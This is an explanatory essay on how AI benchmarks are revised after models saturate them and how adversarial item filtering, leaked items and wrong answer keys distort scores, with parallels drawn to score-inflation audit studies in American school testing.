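# Revising tests after seeing what an AI can pass: what the new scores mean

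## Why tests are revised, and two ways a score can mislead

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 academic questions for comparing AI models. The researchers put each submitted question to several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Leading models scored low on the finished set, a result the researchers call "partially by design".

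A benchmark is a set of questions of this kind with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. Companies, researchers and governments read benchmark scores as evidence of what AI models can do. Models improve quickly, so benchmark writers keep replacing questions that have become too easy, and how they choose the replacements changes what the next score means. School examiners faced a related problem much earlier, because teachers learn what a test tends to contain and prepare pupils for it. Most of the vocabulary for the problem comes from these examiners.

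### What a test samples

In *Measuring Up*, the education researcher Koretz (2011) describes someone who must choose among applicants partly by the strength of their vocabulary. A typical adolescent knows far too many words to test, so the examiner picks a small sample, such as forty words. Strength of vocabulary is the construct, the ability that the examiner wants to measure. The domain is the full range of tasks that the construct covers, here every word an applicant might know. An item is one question on the test together with its answer key or scoring rule. The examiner uses the forty words to estimate how well an applicant knows the rest, much as a newspaper uses a poll to estimate an election result, a comparison that Koretz made in an interview with Education Week (2008). He added that leaving out most of the domain is no great problem when little depends on the result. When much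 depends on it, people have a reason to concentrate on the sampled words, and the sample no longer represents the rest of the domain.

Benchmarks for AI have the same parts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K as an example. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the items are grade-school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the official one. If an item has a wrong key, meaning its official answer is incorrect, a model can lose the mark by reasoning well. The domain's boundaries are less clear than they are for vocabulary. The setters of AIME, an American mathematics competition that pupils sit without calculators, choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score would not predict how it copes with larger numbers. This matters if one counts handling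 larger numbers as part of mathematical reasoning.

That is a question of validity, which is how far evidence and theory support the conclusion someone draws from a score. In the 2014 edition of AERA's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, validity applies to the conclusion and its use, so nobody can call a test valid without saying for what. A vocabulary test might be good evidence of who knows more words but poor evidence of who writes better. For AI, the supporting evidence is patchy. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and that 17.1% drew at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks. One check is whether tests of the same ability agree. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model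 evaluations* (2026) points out, if MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should rise and fall together to some degree.

### Why examiners replace items

The most obvious reason to revise a test is that models reach the top of its scale. Several have passed 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no MMLU score among the published results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but acknowledges that a developer may also drop a benchmark because of cost or positioning.

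Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common the problem is. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the highest level yet reached and the differences among them are too small to distinguish from noise. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. Their index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. The index was 0.7 or more for 29 benchmarks, which means the fifth-best score was at most about 0.6 standard errors below the best.

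The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the study counts a benchmark's items, though. Akhtar and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of items, so 1,000 items count as about 32. They do this to keep very long benchmarks from looking unsaturated merely because they are long. On a 1,000-item benchmark with a best score of 93% and a fifth-best of 90%, the index is about 0.83 under their rule and less than 0.01 if all the items count. When they recalculated the index with full lengths, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, but the ordering changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

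Progress is also harder to detect when scores crowd near the top of a test. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) notes that a step from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of the remaining errors as a step from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as many items to detect. The obvious alternative to a test a hundred times longer is one with harder items. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), an item of difficulty θ separates models at capability level c with power φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where φ is largest when difficulty and capability match, and z is the item's exposure to models and their developers, from 0 to 1. An item that every model solves or every model fails is useless for comparing them.

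The other two reasons for revision both involve exposure. Items leak when someone posts them online and the text enters a training set, and a model can then repeat the answers from memory. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of finding and using figures in a large collection of documents, faced a similar problem because models had already memorized many historical financial statistics. It dropped the questions that models could answer without the documents, but newer models have since learned some of the remaining answers. Developers can also tune a model to a familiar format, or to the sort of problem a benchmark tends to contain, without seeing a single item. That might explain why Akhtar and colleagues found no less saturation among benchmarks with private questions, although only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so they could hardly have detected a difference.

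If a test's items cover the domain well and models answer nearly all of them, the models may simply have mastered the task, so high scores alone don't prove that the test is worn out. Akhtar and colleagues count such mastery as progress. They call for revision when a benchmark can no longer distinguish between models that still differ in ability. An examiner who replaces the items of a mastered test to spread the scores out again is now testing which model is best at whatever is still difficult.

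### Four kinds of revision

In neutral renewal, the examiner writes new items to the old specification without regard to any model's answers. AIME works this way, since its setters write new problems every year for human competitors. Renewal deals with leaked items but does less about tuning, because new items often closely resemble the old ones, as Koretz and Béguin (2010) observe of school tests in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*. Test companies sometimes produce near-copies on purpose, which makes scores from different years easier to compare.

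Audit items are questions within a test that cover its domain but break the patterns examinees prepare for. If the test's straight-line graphs have always sloped upwards, an audit item might show one that slopes downwards. Other audit items cover parts of the curriculum that the test has regularly skipped. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials of audit items, in school mathematics. An audit test serves the same purpose, but it is a separate test of the same domain that examinees have not prepared for. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is usually used as the audit test.

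Extension adds harder material from the same domain, such as problems with more steps in a test of grade-school word problems. The examiner decides beforehand what kind of difficulty to add and accepts whatever scores result. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) goes further and recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark at the start. Starting that low makes the test last longer, but a score of 0.1% on a 1,000-item test is one correct answer, which leaves almost nothing to compare today's models by.

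In adversarial revision, the examiner sees which items a model passes, then drops or rewrites items so that the model fails more of them. This model is called the adversary model. For *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean-language test with images, the examiners gave 68,214 exam questions to four models in turn, removed every question that any of them answered correctly, and ended with 3,466.

Adversarial revision differs from renewing or extending a test because the examinee's own answers decide which items stay. A strong model can do well on a renewed or extended test on the day it appears. An adversarially revised test keeps the items that the adversary model has already failed, so that model's low score follows from the selection unless it does better on a second attempt.

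Some benchmarks apply the rule more strictly than others. In *ARCH-B* (2026), an architecture benchmark, the main pool for human review held the questions that at most two of four models had answered correctly. For *APEX-Accounting* (2026), the examiners kept the ten groups of tasks on which three leading models did worst. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) describe 100 questions written by mathematicians, who could submit a question if no more than three of five models solved it. Many of the mathematicians kept revising after reading the models' replies, even when the question already qualified.

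*OfficeQA Pro* combines two kinds of revision. Removing questions that models could answer from memory kept the test focused on what it is meant to measure, which is finding facts in documents. A later cut, from 246 questions to 133, was adversarial revision because it removed every question that two leading agents had both answered correctly. The easier questions remain in a fuller version of the test, so anyone can compare a model's scores on the two versions.

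### Two opposite errors

A familiar test can overstate ability. In schools this is called score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than mastery of the domain does. Studies with audit tests have found some very large cases. Koretz and Béguin describe two ways teachers produce it without cheating. They may spend more time on topics the test regularly includes and less on others that matter as much. Or they may coach pupils in incidental features of the items. For example, one preparation book for a Massachusetts exam advised readers to rely on the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on the Pythagorean theorem generally have whole-number answers.

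Koretz and Béguin give each component of performance two weights. Its test weight is how much the score changes when that component improves (formally, the partial derivative of the score with respect to it). Its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw. Preparation improves the components with a high test weight. If the components the test leaves out don't change, the score rises faster than the ability.

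A test rebuilt around failures can also go wrong in the other direction. When an examiner removes everything the adversary model can do, those skills get zero weight in the test but remain just as important to the construct. Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial selection because it can systematically remove skills that the task requires and the adversary model already has. In an early case they describe, from 2019, the organisers of SuperGLUE, a suite of language tests, left out most of the tasks researchers had offered because BERT, a leading model of the time, already did as well on them as a majority vote of human crowdworkers. SuperGLUE scores therefore measured performance where BERT had been weak, and a reader who took them to measure language understanding in general would have underrated BERT.

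Faulty questions also tend to be among those that models fail. *ARCH-B* warns that a question every model misses may be hard, ambiguous or invalid. In the Leipzig collection, checks during the later evaluation rounds led contributors to correct four official answers, and three of the corrected answers matched the one GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

Bowman and Dahl grant that the practice can remove items that are easy only because of some trivial regularity in the data. If a model passed the old items by such a shortcut, the original test was misleading, and dropping those items brings the score closer to the model's ability. But if the model passed them because it had the skill, dropping them hides that skill. Both cases can produce the same record of right and wrong answers, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the test.

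### Three conclusions people draw from a score

How much either error matters depends on what the scores are used for. People use them to judge how capable a model is, which of two models is better, and how fast models are improving. A test can be suitable for one of these purposes but not another.

Misleading scores most directly distort claims about a model's ability. An inflated score overstates that ability, while an adversarially revised test tends to understate the adversary model's. A score of 10% on such a test cannot mean that the model handles a tenth of the domain. *KMMMU*, for example, kept only about one in twenty questions from its original pool.

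A ranking can still be reliable if the test is somewhat too easy or too hard for all models alike. It becomes less reliable when conditions differ between models, for instance because one developer prepared for the test and another did not, or because one of the models was the adversary used to select its items. Bowman and Dahl point out that a newcomer can then beat the adversary by making fewer errors or merely different ones. This is because the items that the adversary would have passed and the newcomer failed are no longer on the test.

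Both errors can affect rates of improvement. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) note that theories of score inflation predict steeper gains on American states' own tests than on NAEP, particularly in the early years of a testing programme. After adversarial revision, the adversary models start near the bottom of the scale, and Phan and colleagues caution that small rises there are weak evidence of progress.

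Changes in testing conditions can also make scores misleading. The best score on the Leipzig questions rose from 44 in May 2026 to 91 in September, but the May models worked without web search or code execution and the September models had both. GPT-5.5 solved 44 questions with one attempt at each and 75 with twenty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 without a code interpreter and 90 with one. The newer models are very probably better at mathematics, but the two totals do not show how much better, and Stump and colleagues say that the stages cannot be compared directly. The Leipzig questions stayed the same, but when an examiner replaces the questions too, the usual way to put old and new scores on one scale is to use anchor items, which appear in both versions of the test.

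## Theory: what happens to a score when items are kept because a model failed them

One framework describes both how test preparation distorts a score by changing the examinee and how adversarial revision distorts it by changing the test. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton proposed it in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (2001) to separate meaningful gains on school tests from inflated ones, and Koretz and Béguin later wrote it in a few lines of algebra.

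### Test weights and inference weights

The framework divides performance into elements, a deliberately loose term for anything that affects either the score or the conclusion someone draws from it. Solving a linear equation and coping with multiple-choice questions are both elements. The score is a function of how well the examinee does on each element (π₁, π₂, and so on), written ζ = f(π), and the test weight of element i is λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ. An element's inference weight is its importance to the conclusion, which has no such formula. Koretz and Béguin warn that people seldom spell out inference weights in full and that these weights are hard to express mathematically.

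The two weights can differ in several ways. In one test that Koretz and Béguin mention, coordinate geometry counted for far more than the state's standards warranted, because questions meant to test algebra kept using it. Other elements matter to the conclusion but never appear on the test. A broad subject has many such elements, even if the test touches every heading in the curriculum, because an examiner can test each heading in many ways. Some elements, such as familiarity with a question format, affect the score but don't matter to the conclusion.

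Such mismatches do modest harm when little depends on the result, because pupils who are good at one part of mathematics tend to be good at the others. Preparing for the test weakens that link. Suppose a subject has four equally important topics, each with an inference weight of 0.25, and the test covers only two of them, with a test weight of 0.5 each. Teachers move lesson time to the tested topics, so pupils gain 10 points on each of those and lose 4 on each of the others. The score rises by 10 points, but mastery of the subject rises by only (10 + 10 − 4 − 4)/4 = 3. If the inference weights can be written as numbers wᵢ, the inflation is Σ(λᵢ − wᵢ)Δπᵢ, which is 7 points here.

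Koretz and Béguin call this reallocation. The pupils did improve on the two tested topics, so a breakdown by topic would be accurate and only the total would be misleading. Coaching in the incidental features of items does more damage because it makes the breakdown wrong too. A pupil who learns to eliminate implausible answer options looks better at each topic than they are.

In all of these cases, the pupils' performance changes while the test weights stay fixed. Under adversarial revision, the examiner changes the test weights based on the model's own record, and the model's performance can stay exactly the same.

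### Four skills and two models

A hypothetical domain has four equally important skills, with 100 items for each. Model A passes 95, 90, 85 and 30 of them, for a domain score of 75%. The examiner then keeps only the items that A failed.

| Skill | Passed by A | Items kept | Test weight before | Test weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Second | 90 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
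| Third | 85 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Fourth | 30 | 70 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

The new test has 100 items, 70 of them from the fourth skill, and A scores 0% on the test. Model B passes 60% of the items in every skill, and whether it passes an item is unrelated to whether A does. B therefore scores 60% on the new test, as it did on the old one. Anyone who read the new scores as measures of the domain would prefer B, although A passes 300 of the original 400 items and B passes 240.

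A's score fell for two reasons. To separate them, suppose the examiner keeps the new proportions but uses fresh items of the same kind. A would score 0.05 × 95 + 0.10 × 90 + 0.15 × 85 + 0.70 × 30 = 47.5%. The change in weights therefore accounts for 27.5 points of the fall, and A lost the other 47.5 because the examiner chose items that A had missed. Fresh items restore only those 47.5 points, so B would still lead by 60% to 47.5%. Neutral renewal therefore does not restore the original balance if the examiner writes the new items to the specification of an adversarially revised test.

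The assumption that B fails independently of A overstates B's score on the kept items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same errors, and that the overlap is substantially higher among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those are errors in probability estimates, so the figure doesn't apply directly to passes and failures. If the correlation between A's failures and B's were 0.5, B would pass about 18 of the 100 kept items. Overlap makes B's lead much smaller, but B still scores higher than A if it passes any of the kept items.

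Overlap also distorts the scores of models that had no part in the selection. Suppose a close relative of A passes 285 of the 300 items A passed and 10 of the 100 A failed. Its domain score is about 74%, but it gets 10% on the kept set, where B gets 60%. An examiner might think it fair to compare the two on the kept set, since neither was the adversary model.

Many benchmarks test items on a panel of models and keep those that enough of the models fail. A panel member can then score above zero on the kept items, but Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that a member's own vote can never raise its score on them, provided the same answers are used for both the vote and the score.

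### Items that a model failed by chance

So far we have assumed that A either can or can't do an item. But a model often answers the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a filter based on a single run keeps some items that the model failed by chance. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and the model has a 0.9 chance of passing each of 500 and a 0.3 chance of passing each of the rest. On average it passes 600 and fails 400, with 50 of the failures from the easier half and 350 from the harder half. If the examiner keeps those 400 items and runs the unchanged model again, the model should pass 45 of the easier items and 105 of the harder ones, a total of 150 out of 400, or 37.5%.

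If the adversary model scored 0% when the test was built and 37.5% a few months later, an examiner could easily mistake the rise for progress. A new model with exactly the same abilities would also score about 37.5%, and would seem far better than the adversary model if the examiner published the adversary model's original 0% beside it. Running the adversary model again before publication is an inexpensive way to avoid this false impression.

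The size of the rebound depends on how much luck affected the first run. If p is the model's chance of passing an item, its expected score on the second run is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p. If p were 0.6 for every item, the filter would select only on luck, and the model would return to 60% on the second run. If every p were either 0 or 1, the model would score zero again. In the example, the kept items are harder for this model than the full test, so its score stays well below the original 60%.

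Examiners can reduce the effect of luck by keeping only items that the model fails repeatedly. Requiring two failures leaves 250 items, on which the model would score 31.2% on a third run. Requiring more failures brings the expected score closer to 30%, the model's true rate on the harder half. This makes the baseline more stable but doesn't improve how well the items cover the domain.

The same effect works in reverse on leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains that ranking models by one noisy evaluation selects for favourable noise as well as ability, so the top score tends to overstate that model's ability. This happens even when no item has leaked and every model takes the test once. Keeping the items that one model failed selects for unfavourable noise in that model's results.

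### Wrong keys

Keeping only the items a model failed also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys, and a model solves 80% of the sound items and never matches a wrong key. It fails 190 of the 950 sound items and all 50 of the faulty ones. If the examiner keeps those 240 items, 21% of the new test has wrong keys, compared with 5% of the original.

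A better adversary increases the share of kept items that have wrong keys. A model that solves 95% of the sound items fails only about 47 of them, so items with wrong keys make up 51% of the kept set. If the model solves 99%, they make up 84%. In general, if a fraction e of the items have wrong keys and the model solves a fraction s of the sound ones, the faulty share of the kept set is e/(e + (1 − e)(1 − s)), which approaches 1 as s approaches 1.

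These shares also limit what any later model can score. A model that solved every sound item would get 79% on the first kept set and 49% on the second, and people might well mistake the shortfall for weak reasoning. A model that shared the examiner's misconceptions would score higher than one that was always right. The arithmetic is somewhat pessimistic because it leaves out cases where the adversary matches a wrong key. If the adversary makes the same mistake as the examiner, it passes the faulty item and the filter drops it.

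Much the same happens with ambiguous items. Bowman and Dahl give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich", on which competent English speakers can disagree. They cite earlier work that found significant ambiguity in 20% of the examples across several datasets of this type. If 200 of 1,000 items are ambiguous, and a model agrees with the official answer on half of those and on 80% of the rest, ambiguous items make up 20% of the test but 38% of the items the model fails.

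The filter also makes wrong keys easier to find. In the first example, it cut the pile from 1,000 items to 240 and kept all 50 with wrong keys, so experts who recheck the failures will find every error with about a quarter of the work. Rechecking the failures before publication prevents the harm from wrong keys, but it can't remove the distortions due to weights and luck, because a sound item can be unrepresentative of the domain, and a model can fail it by chance.

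### Coverage and precision

Bowman and Dahl's complaint about lost coverage holds even when the answer keys are correct. They call filtering "mode-seeking", meaning that the items cluster where the adversary model is weak instead of covering everything the task requires. The skills the model has mastered best lose the most coverage. In the four-skill example, A's best skill falls from a quarter of the test to a twentieth, and it would have disappeared from the test if A had passed all 100 of those items.

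They propose that if a benchmark is valid, a clear improvement on it should bring a similar improvement on any other reasonable test of the same task. The kept set fails this standard, because replacing A with B raises the score on it by 60 points but lowers the domain score by 15. They also point out that if a model makes any errors, anyone could build a test from only the items it got wrong. Even a model that passed 399 of the 400 items would score zero on such a test, and that zero would show what the model got wrong but not how much it got right.

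Bowman and Dahl also worry about incentives. Developers could climb a filtered leaderboard with models that are "different without being better". For example, they could avoid the data used to train the adversary, hoping that the new model would fail on different items. Bowman and Dahl would still accept adversarial testing in periodic competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid items that each of several systems fails, alongside frequent ordinary tests. Such a competition looks for weaknesses in every system, so the selection doesn't disadvantage only one model.

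The case for filtering rests on precision. Esposito and Zhang treat a public score as the sum of the system's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. The noise shrinks as the items, taken together, better distinguish between models. An item distinguishes best when its difficulty matches the models' capability. As models improve, they pass the easy items nearly every time, so those items contribute less and less, and most of the useful signal comes from items near the frontier of what models can do.

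Esposito and Zhang assume this peak without measuring it, but item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate item difficulty and examinee ability together, firmly supports the assumption. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives a standard formula for the information an item yields about ability, a²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer and a is how sharply that chance rises with ability. For a given a, the information is greatest at p = 0.5, and an item that a model passes 99% of the time yields about 1/25 as much. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) also finds that the most informative items in HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, are among those whose difficulty is close to the model's ability.

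In three domains that *DualEval* (2026) examined, the most informative 10% of items reproduced the ranking from the full set with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. The paper recommends retiring the least informative items and recalculating which items to keep as models improve. Choosing items by difficulty alone was less reliable, because an item of the right difficulty may still fail to distinguish better models from worse ones, for example if its answer key is wrong. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared two reasonable ways of computing how informative an item is, one using a single best estimate of the item's properties and the other averaging over the uncertainty in them. The rank correlation between the two was 0.28 at the 25th percentile of model ability and −0.40 at the 75th, so they can select different items.

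In the earlier chance example, filtering raises this measure by 30% per item. With equal a for all items, p(1 − p) averages 0.15 over the full test of 1,000 items and 0.195 over the 400 failures. The total drops from 150 to 78, because the discarded items also contributed to it. Filtering therefore helps the examiner only if they refill the test with items of the more informative sort, or if each item is so expensive to run that they want a shorter test.

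An item that a model fails is also not necessarily near the frontier. A strict filter, such as one that keeps only questions every model on the panel fails repeatedly, pushes p towards zero, where the formula implies that items give almost no information about those models. Such items may become informative when better models arrive, so a strict filter may be more useful for later comparisons than for current ones.

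The precision argument and the coverage argument are compatible because they concern different terms in Esposito and Zhang's equation. Their result about noise holds the systematic bias fixed, but adversarial selection can reduce the noise while increasing the bias. The information formula doesn't show this because it places every item on a single scale of ability. For model A, items from the fourth skill have the highest p(1 − p), at 0.21 compared with about 0.05 for the first skill, so they are the most informative items for locating A on such a scale. But they mainly measure how good A is at the fourth skill. That may be enough to rank models if ability in the four skills rises and falls together across them, but it isn't enough for a model as uneven as A.

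School testing offers a precedent for this trade-off. An Edutopia article notes that a question spreads scores most when about half of pupils answer it correctly. It contends that test developers learned to reach that level by linking questions to family background, since social class varies widely and changes slowly. These questions spread scores very well, but they partly measured pupils' family background.

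An examiner can pursue precision without giving up coverage by fixing each skill's share of the test first, then looking for harder items within each skill. In the example, this would mean 25 items per skill. A's failures supply enough items for the fourth skill but only 5, 10 and 15 for the others, so someone would have to write 45 new difficult items in skills that A has largely mastered. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of writing items rises at an increasing rate as the items get harder. They cite pay data from micro1, a company that supplies experts for this kind of work. Tech Policy Press identifies Esposito as micro1's chief economist, so it would be better to have a second source for the cost estimate.

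Passed items may also be more informative than the formula implies, since it uses only right and wrong marks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates capability from the transcripts of correct answers to items that the three strongest reference models had all solved on the first attempt. Two models can reach the same answer with different degrees of skill. When the researchers required up to eight models to have solved each item, the estimates changed most for the weaker models. The researchers suggest that the stricter rule may drop the items on which strong and weak solutions are easiest to tell apart. Deleting every item that current models pass removes this evidence along with the uninformative marks.

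### What repeated rounds can achieve

Some adversarial revision is meant to produce better models rather than to compare existing ones. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) study whether models keep improving when a benchmark grows in rounds. In each round, developers train a model on the current data, annotators look for cases it gets wrong, and the organisers add those cases to the data for the next model.

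The theory represents the domain as a fixed distribution D of all the cases that matter. In round t, developers train a classifier on the current data Dₜ until its error rate on that data is at most ε. Annotators then return all the cases in D that this classifier gets wrong, in their natural proportions. The next round's data are an equal mixture of the initial data D₀ and every error set found so far. At the end, all the classifiers vote on each case, and the process succeeds if the majority vote has a low error rate on D.

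If developers could reach zero error on each round's data, three rounds would be enough. Each new classifier would correctly classify every case its predecessors got wrong, so no two would share a mistake, and at least two of the three would be right on any case.

Real training leaves some error, so Shirali and colleagues bound how often two classifiers can fail together. Assume that the initial data match D. The first classifier errs on at most ε of the cases. Half of the second one's data are the first one's errors, so it can repeat at most a fraction 2ε of those errors, and the two fail together on at most 2ε² of all cases. Adding the limits for the other two pairs (3ε² and 6ε²) gives a majority error of at most 11ε² after three rounds, which is 2.75% if ε is 5% and 0.11% if ε is 1%. If the initial data differ from D, the bound has an extra term proportional to ε times the difference,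 so a benchmark that starts with poor coverage may get much less from the procedure.

More rounds don't always help. For any number of rounds from three up, and any weighting of the mixture, Shirali and colleagues construct an example in which the majority vote still errs at a rate of at least ε²/8. Every classifier in the example fails on the same small core of cases and on a new batch of others. The core makes up so little of each error set that the next classifier can fail on it again and still meet the target of ε. Voting can't correct these errors because all the classifiers share them.

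This is a worst case. At ε = 5%, the floor is about 0.03%, far below the 2.75% guaranteed after three rounds, so later rounds could still reduce the error considerably. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that the error shrinks faster than ε². To see how often progress stalls in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process with small neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of labelled images, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. They used only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible in principle. The majority vote levelled off above zero error on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, runs whose early classifiers shared the kind of common core found in the proof tended to end with more errors (a correlation of 0.46). The simulations suggest the obstacle is realistic, but networks this small are weak evidence about the level at which a modern model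 would stall.

Label errors also make this problem worse. Suppose a fraction δ of the cases have random labels, and δ is larger than ε. No classifier can do well on those cases, so annotators keep finding failures among them. Shirali and colleagues prove that the randomly labelled cases come to make up a substantial fixed share of the data, for a number of rounds that grows with δ/ε. Models trained on such data may then do unexpectedly badly on the correctly labelled cases. This is the wrong-key problem again, but now developers are also training on the faulty items.

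The organisers can reduce the error further, to the order of ε³, by running the three-round procedure three times, feeding the combined model's failures from each run into the next, and then taking a vote of the three combined models. This design takes nine rounds of model building, and its error also has a floor, at ε³/2.

The theory optimistically assumes that annotators find every type of failure, that data are unlimited and, except in the result on random labels, that a perfect classifier exists. Shirali and colleagues argue that these assumptions strengthen their negative results, since a process that stalls under ideal conditions is unlikely to do better under ordinary ones. But the assumptions also make the predicted rapid improvement in the first three rounds less likely in practice, because real annotators find only some of a model's failures.

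The theorems also concern the error of trained models on a fixed domain, D, not the score on the latest benchmark. A model could score near zero on each new set of failures while its error on D fell steadily, or do better on each set while its error on D stayed the same. The procedure covered by the guarantee is also milder than the filters in the worked examples, because it keeps the initial data in the mixture. With equal weights, those data still make up a third of the mixture in the third round, whereas a test built only from the latest model's failures contains none of the cases that model gets right.

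## Audit studies: comparing a familiar test with an unfamiliar one

Nobody can give a pupil or a model every task in a domain, so researchers who suspect inflation draw a second sample of tasks, called an audit test. They measure how much scores rose over the same period on the audit test and on the test people prepare for, and treat the difference as inflation. The two tests usually have different scales, so school researchers often convert each gain into standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. If scores rise by 0.6 standard deviations on a state's own test and by 0.2 on the audit test, the estimated inflation is 0.4 standard deviations.

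### What the comparison assumes

The subtraction assumes that both tests sample the same domain, which is never exactly true. *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains* (Koretz and Hamilton, 2003) points out that even a meaningful gain probably won't carry over in full, because the two tests support somewhat different conclusions. Suppose schools get better at teaching fractions and nothing else changes. If fractions make up a fifth of the state test and a tenth of the audit test, scores on the audit test will rise half as much, even though the whole gain is real. Koretz and Hamilton therefore think the simple comparison is useful only when the two trends differ greatly.

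Pupils must also try about equally hard on both tests, but they have little reason to try hard on the audit test if they know it has no consequences. Koretz and Béguin note that this is less of a problem for comparing trends than for comparing scores at one date. If low effort reduces audit scores by five points every year, the difference looks like inflation in any single year but doesn't affect the gain from one year to the next.

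The pupils who take the two tests must be comparable too. A school can raise its average without its pupils learning more, for instance by leaving more of its weakest pupils out of a test. If schools do this more on one test than on the other, part of the gap between the trends comes from differences in who took the tests.

### A district that changed its test

In an early study, *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) dealt with these problems by using several audit tests with different weaknesses. They studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. Until 1986 the district used a commercial multiple-choice test, which they call Test C, and then it switched to a similar product, Test B. The district published its results as grade equivalents, in which 4.3 means the typical score of a pupil three months into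 fourth grade. Third-graders took the test in spring, when the national average was 3.7.

In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in 1986, the last year of Test C, and 3.7 in the first year of Test B. By 1990 the median was back up to 4.3. The published results looked like one bad year followed by a full recovery. The researchers then gave the abandoned Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months below the median in 1986, when teachers were still preparing pupils for that test.

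The 1986 and 1990 scores came from the same test with the same norms, so differences in content between Tests B and C can't explain the fall. A change in the pupils might explain it, since scores tended to fall further in schools where minority enrolment grew. But the correlation was weak (−0.31 in mathematics), and average minority enrolment across the schools had hardly changed.

About 750 pupils took both tests in 1990. The median pupil's national percentile was lower on the old test in every subject:

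| Subject | Test B (familiar) | Test C (audit) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 51 | 16 |
| Vocabulary | 48 | 35 | 13 |
| Reading | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The small gap in reading makes sense because there was hardly any gain to inflate. The district's reading scores dropped by eight months when it switched to Test B and had recovered only one of those months by 1990. Even so, pupils in 1990 did about four months worse on the old reading test than pupils had in 1986, perhaps because teachers had stopped preparing them for it.

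Pupils may not have tried hard on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with new items in the same format, a few weeks after the district's own testing. Scores stayed within one month and two percentile points of the district's results. Practice on the first form may have hidden a small drop in scores from lower effort, but it is unlikely to have hidden a drop of six or seven months.

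The same check helps assess a rival explanation. *Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]* attributes inflated scores to lax test security, whatever the stakes, and argues that the few studies attributing them to high stakes left out important variables. If teachers in this district had drilled pupils on leaked items, the pupils should have done worse on the parallel form, which had different items. They didn't, so leaks are unlikely to be the main cause here. But the parallel-form sample was small, and its pupils scored higher than the district's typical pupil, so this is weak evidence about the rest of the district and no evidence about other places.

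The researchers also wrote a test that matched Test B's content but included open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. Pupils find such formats harder anyway, so the researchers used results from two other districts to match scores on the new test to scores on Test B. After that adjustment, pupils in the study district still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than they had on Test B. Since the content was the same, much of this gap probably came from practice with Test B's question formats.

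Inflation also varied widely among schools. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B, one of them by more than three years, while five others scored slightly higher on Test C. Ranking schools by their Test B results would therefore have rewarded some for gains that disappeared on Test C. These results were preliminary and covered one grade in one district, but later studies of whole states found gaps at least as striking.

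### Kentucky, Texas, Chicago and New York

In the early 1990s Kentucky introduced a test based on its own teaching standards, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Koretz argued in his Education Week interview that aligning a test this closely with the curriculum does not make it safe to teach to, as many people had expected, because a test can cover the right material and still lead teachers to neglect other material that matters. He added that KIRIS had produced some of the most serious score inflation on record. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* summarises a 1995 study by Hambleton and colleagues in which fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. It also lists Koretz and Barron's 1998 study of Kentucky among several that found gains on state tests two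 to six times as large as those on NAEP.

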